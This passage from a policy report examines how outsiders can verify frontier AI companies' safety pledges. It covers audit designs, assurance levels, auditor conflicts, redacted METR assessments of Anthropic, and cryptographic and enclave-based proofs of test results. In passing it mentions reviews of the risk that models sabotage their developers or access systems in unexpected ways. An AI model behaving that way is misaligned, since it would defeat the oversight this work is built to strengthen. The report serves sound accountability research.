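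A reviewer can combine the two approaches by checking the date of every release's risk assessment, then checking a random sample of the test logs behind those assessments. The reviewer should also check records that look odd, but count them separately because they aren't part of the random sample.

### The company's right to reply

Reviewers can wrongly find a company noncompliant, which could do it serious damage. Brundage and colleagues would let the company see draft findings, correct factual errors and supply evidence that the auditors missed. For example, a log might seem to show that a test ended at 2 a.m. the day after a release. The company could point out that the log uses London time and that the test ended the previous evening in California, before the release.

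This right also lets the company press for softer conclusions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, with arbitration for disputes the two sides can't resolve. A reader can then see what the company objected to and how the auditors dealt with it.

The review also needs to have consequences. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company decide beforehand which actions, such as releasing a model, it would delay if the reviewer found it noncompliant in key areas. Otherwise, the company could release the model despite a damning report. But a company in a hurry may make only a superficial fix.

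### Who could carry out the review?

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have reviewed compliance in many industries and are used to handling confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models deeply but have no experience of compliance reviews. Security auditors can judge how well a company protects its systems but may know less about how it makes decisions. Law firms are good at interviews and can sometimes keep findings legally privileged, which might benefit the company more than the public. The other two kinds are consulting firms and smaller AI audit firms.

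No single kind of firm has all the necessary skills, so Homewood and colleagues favour combinations for anything beyond a basic review. They outline three versions:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal reports, approval records and staff interviews | Also observation of daily work, system logs and model tests |
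| Method | Grade the framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| If the company is noncompliant | No delay to its plans | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They believe leading companies could manage either of the first two versions in their first review. The minimalist version would add little to a report card, however, because it mostly checks management systems, as the chemical industry's certification did. The more ambitious version could show whether a risk report existed before a release and who had read it. Only the comprehensive version lets the reviewer look directly at the logs, which would be necessary to confirm that the company tested the same version of the model that it released.

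Annual reviews are predictable, so staff may behave better when one is due. A company could instead schedule a review before each major release, when good behaviour is most useful. Companies would probably resist this because it might delay the release. For a promise about releases, a yearly review of every model released since the previous review seems a reasonable compromise, although it would find breaches only after they had happened.

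### What does a clean result mean?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit result deserves. Two auditors could both report that they found no problems, for example, even though one tested for three weeks and the other spent three years inside the company. The proposal's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader can conclude | What the auditors could still miss | Cost |
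|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests on several versions of one system, with some internal documents | The auditors found no glaring problems in that system | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | The company did what it says in the areas the auditors examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
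| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The finding is very likely true, and the company has hidden no major training run | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The finding holds even if the company tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

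At AAL-1, the auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples of AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

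In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting companies' secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with significant investment soon. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access close to an employee's. Such an assessor has some of the long-term presence that AAL-3 requires, but may not have the authority to examine everything.

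The promises in the Seoul pledge would need different assurance levels. AAL-2 fits the promise to assess models before release well. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors at this level could report, for example, that they "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". The promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high is much harder to check, because a company could break it by training a model that it never discloses, and auditors at AAL-2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Ruling out such deception would take AAL-3, which nobody has yet shown to be practical.

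### The industry's view

Companies have described outside assessment in more modest terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out practices that the association's members use or have considered. According to the paper, outsiders can confirm the developer's own tests, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

Confirmation comes closest to a compliance review. The outsiders might rerun some of the developer's tests, usually those with results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. They might examine whether the tests measure the right thing, for example whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make weapons or just knowledge of microbiology. They might also follow the developer's reasoning from the test results to the decision to release. The forum accepts that such a review of documents shows how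 safeguards are supposed to work but gives limited insight into how they perform under stress.

The forum says outside assessment should complement a company's internal safety work, not replace it. Its report expressly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance, so it leaves open whether members would accept the kind of review that Homewood and colleagues propose.

The main disagreement is over how much access reviewers should get. The forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", while Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to satisfy outsiders, with security strong enough to satisfy the company. These principles could lead to the same arrangement if everyone agreed on what was necessary, but a company that decides this alone can leave out the record that would show a breach. The confidentiality agreement should therefore let the reviewer request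 more records and have someone independent rule on any refusal.

### Who pays the reviewer?

Philanthropy and AI companies currently fund most outside assessment. A reviewer who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on it, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors rely on a few large clients. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors also have a reason to be strict, because companies tend to hire auditors with good reputations and a lenient auditor could lose its own.

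Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit.
- Audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting and disclose their financial ties.
- People who move between an AI company and an audit firm wait for a period before working on that company's audits.
- Audit firms avoid depending heavily on one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but this may be too strict for frontier AI, which has so few companies.

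Under these rules, the company would still choose and pay its auditor. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The money could also come from an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted to see progress towards one by the end of 2026. For AAL-3, they say that someone other than the audited company must pay.

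AI evaluators may have a conflict of interest as reviewers. Homewood and colleagues advise companies to choose a reviewer who doesn't sell them other services, such as model evaluations. But their more ambitious version of the review includes an AI evaluator, and the best-qualified ones may already be testing the company's models. An evaluator in that position might have to judge whether the company paid enough attention to the evaluator's own test results. The accounting firm could handle that question while the evaluator works on others.

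### Too few qualified people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people outside the companies work full-time evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The British AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but it is a government body with its own work to do.

If a team of six spent four months on each of the 20 Seoul signatories, the reviews would take about 40 person-years. That would occupy a large share of the existing workforce, but it might be possible, particularly if accountants and security auditors did the parts that don't require knowledge of AI. Repeating the reviews every year at AAL-3 would be much harder.

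Brundage and colleagues want to enlarge the pool of auditors with an accreditation programme and extra training for academics, who often have the technical skills already. They would also protect auditors from some lawsuits, because a small firm might otherwise decline to audit the riskiest systems for fear that a company would sue over an honest but damaging finding. They add that either the developer or the auditor must still be liable for harm. To keep quality from falling as the field grows, they propose an oversight body, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron, that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

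Many experts have worked for an AI company or own shares in one, so excluding them all would worsen the shortage of reviewers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could still do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

### Keeping the records safe

Each additional person who sees a company's secrets could leak them or become a target for hackers. A reviewer who works for several developers could also carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

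The company usually brings the reviewer to the records. It can provide a reading room on its premises, lend out monitored laptops and log every file the reviewer opens. It can also divide the work so that the person who checks the security system never sees the training methods. Companies use similar arrangements in mergers, where a "clean team" studies a rival's confidential data and stays out of any decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict. Homewood and colleagues add that a company can vet reviewers much as it vets its recruits.

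The reviewer's tests must also be kept secret from the company, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that the company can't observe, and a promise from the company not to keep or train on the test questions without the auditors' consent.

These precautions reduce the risk without removing it. But companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues also note that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, so excluding reviewers doesn't guarantee secrecy. A good reviewer may also find security weaknesses in time for the company to fix them before a theft.

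### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies promised President Trump that they would bring in outside auditors. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is a voluntary national pledge rather than a summit commitment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of SpaceX. Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call six weeks later.

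The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to monitor risks, outside audits and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord gave no dates for any of this. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
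|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The audits still have no common standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells this kind of audit and would benefit from stricter rules, but her point is sound. She mentions a new service from the American accountants' association and the certifier AIUC that could form part of a standard. It combines an established security audit with quarterly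 technical tests of AI agents.

The deadlines also come in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs the internal standards that the auditor would presumably check. The company could write easy standards after agreeing on the price and scope, unless the contract allows criteria that the auditor helps choose.

The audits may not reveal much about the summit pledges either. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is an important risk, but the Seoul promises also cover others, such as help with biological weapons and the theft of model weights. An auditor already inside the company could check some of those promises at little extra cost if the company agreed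 to include them in the audit.

It is unclear whether the accord will stay voluntary. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Stan reported that, as of 6 December, the pledges remained voluntary and the auditors had no completion date. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who would start months later.

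## What can a reviewer publish when the evidence stays secret?

A reviewer who has read a company's test logs usually can't publish them. The public gets a statement about the logs instead, and what readers can learn depends heavily on the statement's form.

### Five forms of statement

Suppose a reviewer checks whether a company assessed ten models before releasing them. The company assessed nine in time, but finished the biological-weapons tests on the tenth three days after its release. The reviewer could publish any of the following:

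| Form | What it would contain here | What a reader can infer | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of the review | An outside firm reviewed the company in May | An outsider saw some of the records | The result |
| Verdict | Partially compliant | The company broke its promise at least once | Whether the breach involved one model or nine |
| Verdict with reasons | Nine assessments in time, one three days late | How serious the breach was, if the reviewer is right | Whether the records support the reviewer |
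| Report with redactions | Dates, methods and reasoning for all ten models, without the test questions | Whether the visible reasoning holds up | Whether the hidden parts would change the picture |
| Full report | All of the reviewer's findings and evidence | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Whether the company gave the reviewer complete and genuine records |

Homewood and colleagues describe similar options and give precedents for the least revealing ones. Technology companies advertise their security certificates but show the audit reports only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. The World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps the results of its plant reviews confidential, although a plant may disclose that a review took place. Secrecy has some advantages. Staff may talk more openly to a reviewer whose findings will stay private, and hackers can't target a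 reviewer they don't know about. But publishing only the fact that a review took place gives outsiders very little assurance and gives the company little reason to fix what the reviewer found.

In the minimalist version of a compliance review, the company acknowledges the review and decides for itself whether to disclose the result. In the more ambitious version, it publishes the overall result and gives a summary privately to business customers, industry bodies and governments. In the comprehensive version, it publishes the summary and shares the details privately. Even then, anyone compiling a public report card would have only a summary to work from.

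Good results are also less informative if the company can decide whether to publish them after seeing them. A company could commission two reviews and mention only the better one. If it announces a review without the result, readers may suspect that it failed, but they couldn't distinguish it from a company that passed and keeps all its audits private. The company and the reviewer can avoid this by agreeing on the form of the public statement before the review starts.

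A verdict published without its reasons can mislead readers. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, in which the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A reader told only that METR agreed would have thought that Anthropic had made its case, but METR found the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

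A summary can also hide more than a redacted report, because a black bar at least shows that something is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the same Anthropic report had no specific redactions to comment on, yet relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reader who saw no black bars could easily have assumed the report was complete.

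### Publication terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had made six METR staff embedded assessors, with access close to that of employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) wrote that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight and transparency.

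Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits their daily access, but examiners have legal powers and a bank can't send them away, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had supported outside tests of early model versions, mostly for particular capabilities such as hacking or planning laboratory work.

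Both companies let the assessors draw their own conclusions and keep some control over the evidence. OpenAI has brought in a wider range of expertise, but an assessor with an agreed scope may be unable to follow a problem outside it. Readers therefore need to know the scope to interpret a report that finds no problems.

Delaying publication is reasonable when a security flaw has not been fixed. It is much harder to justify when the finding concerns a model the company is about to release, because readers would get the warning too late. OpenAI's terms would be much weaker if an assessor had to accept every delay the company requested.

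A broad right to redact can come close to a veto over publication. If a company may remove any non-public fact, it could remove the reviewer's main finding, which is non-public until the reviewer publishes it. The reviewer can guard against this by reserving the right to state its overall conclusion and to disclose that the company made redactions.

The reviewer and the companies can also agree on which facts may be published before anyone writes the public text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This probably gives companies less influence over the wording, but because the text has no black bars, readers can't see that a fact was withheld unless METR mentions it.

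### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how such terms can work. METR wanted to know how much faster the company was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research.

METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mainly for data analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included training metrics, the computing power used for training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for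 a future model.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records for their scores. Publishing the full report would not have changed that.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

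Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR writes that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers speed up. METR found some of the redacted material hard even to describe without revealing it.

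This right to redact seems broader than the "narrow" one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR had started work two months before that announcement, so different terms may have applied. Or "narrow" may describe the type of information Anthropic can redact, not the amount, in which case an assessor could lose most of its best evidence under the announced terms too.

The redactions affected some conclusions more than others. METR could publish an analysis based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only these figures could reasonably believe that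 the acceleration was quite modest. METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration, based partly on evidence that the reader can't see.

The estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration is even harder to check. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this conclusion. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress again.

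Even so, outsiders could do something with the facts that Anthropic let through. In informal polls, its staff had estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra compared it with a calculation of her own:

1. If better software alone had doubled overall progress, progress in software would have to be roughly two to three times as fast as before, because computing power also contributes to the total.
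2. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as research advances, so the necessary speed-up might by now be about ten times.

Her result is close to the staff's estimate, which shows that the two published figures are compatible. No outsider could have checked this if METR had released only a verdict. The match doesn't confirm METR's conclusion, because she started by assuming that progress had doubled, and she calls her result very uncertain.

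Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

That argument combines two kinds of harm. Helping a rival catch up would hurt Anthropic, and it could also hurt the public if faster development leaves less time to make models safe. The redactions may have been justified, but almost any detailed evidence of how a company speeds up its research could help a rival do the same, so this argument could justify redacting nearly everything a reader would want to see.

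### What the August risk report left out

Anthropic also let METR compare the public and private versions of its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

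Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator. It suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that point. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when it observes or expects research progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

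The public sentence was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97, and checking public documents would not have revealed the problem. METR found it because it had read both versions and was free to publish the comparison.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. Anthropic had already said it might meet the threshold imminently, so METR's reports may not have prompted the change.

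### Applying the method to summit pledges

METR was examining Anthropic's own safety policy, not anything the company had promised at the summits in Seoul, New Delhi or Paris. But a reviewer of a summit pledge would face much the same problem. The company has made a public promise and holds the evidence, and it wants to keep some of it from its rivals. Under Seoul commitment II, companies also promise to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, which is similar to the question METR examined.

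Many summit promises should be easier to report on than the rate of progress METR had to estimate from training data that competitors would very much want. Anthropic's reason for redacting that evidence would hardly apply to the dates and version numbers that show whether a company assessed a model before release.

### Making a redacted report credible

Homewood and colleagues warn that readers may suspect redactions of being arbitrary or of hiding bad results. Readers can't tell from a redaction whether it covers a trade secret or a broken commitment. Several safeguards would make a redacted report easier to trust, and the Anthropic case only partly used them.

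The company should give a reason for each redaction. For example, it might explain that a paragraph contains training figures for an unreleased model, that a competitor could use them, and that the company will release them when the model comes out. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But it quotes Anthropic's reason for the redactions as a group, which makes any one of them hard to judge.

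Answering a question on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato named three things that METR had redacted from its earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He added that none of them had affected METR's conclusions, which makes such redactions much easier to be open about.

The reviewer should also say whether the redactions mislead readers. Suppose a reviewer has ten pieces of evidence, six that suggest a company kept its promise and four that suggest it didn't. If the company redacts those four, readers see only the evidence in its favor. The reviewer would need to tell them that the conclusion depends on hidden evidence, and that the hidden evidence suggests the company didn't keep its promise.

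METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings relied significantly on redacted information, and it disclosed that reliance at the top of its report. It was less able to tell readers which conclusions the redacted evidence supported, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's own conclusions take all the evidence into account, so readers who trust its judgement have little reason to think the redactions distorted the result, but the report is much less useful to readers who don't.

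The verdict also has to state the uncertainty, because many people will read nothing else. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the rate as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without METR's range.

A second reviewer with full access would help readers who doubt the first. METR has done this for Anthropic's own reports. In October 2025, METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and found the redactions justified on balance. In its review of the August report, METR also corrected the impression that the public version gave.

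Nobody appears to have done the same for METR's own assessment. A second opinion would be especially useful here because the METR team was not unanimous and Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Where the evidence has to stay secret, a second reader could do some of this checking by seeing whether the evidence matches the reviewer's description and whether the conclusion is reasonable given that evidence.

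The second reader could be another evaluator or a government body. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should see METR's full report. Homewood and colleagues propose that governments could receive detailed results and vouch for a review's reliability, much as with bank examinations, but warn that companies might then become more guarded with the reviewer. OpenAI could perhaps arrange a second reading more easily by letting one of its four assessors read another's unredacted draft.

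Finally, the company should release redacted material once it is no longer sensitive. Anthropic's stated reason will weaken as rivals discover the same methods. A contract could set a release date, say 18 months after publication, and require the company to persuade someone independent before delaying it. The company would then have less reason to redact something merely because it was embarrassing, since readers would eventually see it.

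Neither METR nor Anthropic appears to have set such a date. Later release would do little for people who have to make decisions now. If METR is right, Anthropic's models improve as much in 18 months as they used to in three years, so by then the evidence would describe models the company had long since replaced. Some material, such as the design of a security system the company still uses, should also stay secret however old it is.

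## Can cryptography and secure hardware prove a claim without revealing the data?

Readers of METR's redacted report have to trust METR. For some narrower claims, cryptography or special hardware can replace part of that trust by letting outsiders check the evidence without seeing the data behind it. *Guidance for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris* (Depp, Egan et al., 2024) urged the summit to advance such methods because companies and governments hesitate to give outsiders unrestricted access to their models.

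Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls protecting both sides' information "mutual privacy".

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. Its safety framework sets a limit of 55% for scores on an outside evaluator's test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens. The company wants to show that the model it releases was given this test before 1 June and scored below 55%, but it won't share the model's weights, and the evaluator won't share the questions.

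### Fixing the plan in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Two files could in theory share a fingerprint, but finding such a pair with a good 256-bit function would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

To commit to a file m, the company picks a long random number r, computes C = H(m, r) and publishes only C. Later it can reveal m and r. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and if the result is C, the company has not changed the file.

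The random number r keeps the file secret in the meantime. If the company hashed only its threshold, a rival could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Adding a long, secret r makes this guessing infeasible.

In the example, the company commits in early May to a test plan that gives the threshold, the scoring rule and the number of attempts allowed. The evaluator commits to the questions, so it can't swap in harder or easier ones. The company also commits to the model's weights. It can open the commitment to the plan after the release, but it can't open the commitment to the weights without publishing the model.

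The commitment also needs a date that the company can't alter. A public log run by someone else would provide one, if entries can be added but not changed. An entry shows that the file existed by that date, but not that it was the only file. A company could commit to ten plans with different thresholds and later reveal the one that suited it, so the log should allow only one plan per model.

A cryptographic commitment takes little computing power to make and could settle some disputes on its own. If Google had logged a commitment to its Gemini 2.5 Pro test results before releasing the model on 25 March 2025, it could later have shown a reviewer the file and proved that the results existed before the release.

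### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets the company show that a statement about a secret file is true without showing the file. Here the statement would be that the company knows weights and a random number that produce the published C, and that a model with those weights gets fewer than 550 of the 1,000 questions right. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define the properties that such a proof needs:

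- Completeness: if the statement is true and the company follows the procedure, an honest checker accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating company has only a negligible chance of getting the checker to accept.
- Zero knowledge: the checker learns nothing about the weights or the model's intermediate calculations, except that the statement is true.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for a language model. The company first rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers. Most of the model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. A procedure called sumcheck lets the checker verify such a sum without redoing it.

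Sumcheck lets a checker verify a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30. In each round the company sends a simple polynomial, and the checker replies with a random number. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. Since the random number can take about 2^256 values, a false polynomial will almost certainly differ from the true one at that point. The company then has to keep defending a false value until the last round, when the checker compares it with the committed weights and catches the error. Random masking keeps the messages from revealing the weights. For functions that aren't sums of products, the company proves that each input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table.

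In the protocol that Liang and colleagues propose, the evaluator sets the scoring rule and the acceptable range, the company commits to the model, and then the evaluator chooses the questions. This order keeps the company from tuning the model to the questions. But the company has to run the model on them to produce the proof, which reveals them, so the evaluator can't safely reuse them for the company's next model.

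A proof of this kind therefore meets only half of the example's requirements. It also assumes that the checker knows the model's architecture, which companies often keep confidential. But it can hide the exact score. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes a way to prove that a model's score on a text is above or below a threshold without revealing the score. The result is a sign of whether the text was in the training data. The company in the example could use the same idea to prove that it passed without revealing its score of 41%.

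### How long do the proofs take?

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. The earliest demonstrations covered tiny models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) reports taking 46 minutes to prove a single step of a language model with 250,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) cut the time for a model of that size to seconds on a laptop. *Sable* (2026) works with models more than 100,000 times larger. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.

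| System | Parameters | Reported proving time | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 (history) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per step | Needed a key file of 219 gigabytes |
| zkLLM, 2024 (history) | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One data-centre graphics processor (GPU) |
| *Jolt Atlas*, 2026 | 250,000 | 14 seconds | Ran on a laptop |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Covers the main operations, not a complete proof |
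| *Sable*, 2026 | 32 billion | Roughly 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token | Does not yet hide the weights |

The times are not directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and proved different things. *Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, but part of that gain comes from a faster GPU.

If each of the 1,000 questions in the example takes 500 tokens, the test has 500,000 tokens. At zkLLM's rate, a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 54 hours. At *Sable*'s rate, a proof for a 32-billion-parameter model would take two to three hours. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which is about as fast as *Sable*'s rate.

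It is less clear whether proofs will work for the largest models. *Sable* cites another system, FlashProve, which does hide the weights. It takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter in use, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would need about eight hours for the test. But that figure is for texts of 1,024 tokens, and many tests of dangerous abilities give a model a long task that can take far more tokens. Xia and colleagues found that provers run out of memory before the speed of moving data limits them.

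Faster methods usually check less or reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, while its own method commits to the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds. That method then checks selected paths through the network instead of every operation, and it reveals the weights and intermediate values on those paths.

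### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave can hide both the model and the questions. It is a protected part of a processor that runs a program on data the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It also computes a fingerprint of the enclave's software and signs it, producing a statement called an attestation.

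Before sending any data, each side checks the attestation's signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If the software is public, anyone can rebuild it from source and calculate the expected fingerprint. The attestation also includes a fresh random number from the person checking, so the operator can't pass off an old attestation as new.

The two sides may also want to hide some of their code from each other. A company's code for running its model can contain trade secrets, but the evaluator has to be sure that this code won't copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side black out parts of its code, while the enclave's software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

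In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe the closest published design to the worked example. Their enclave takes an encrypted model, test code and questions, runs the test, and signs the result together with the fingerprints of all three. They tried it on a compressed version of the open 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

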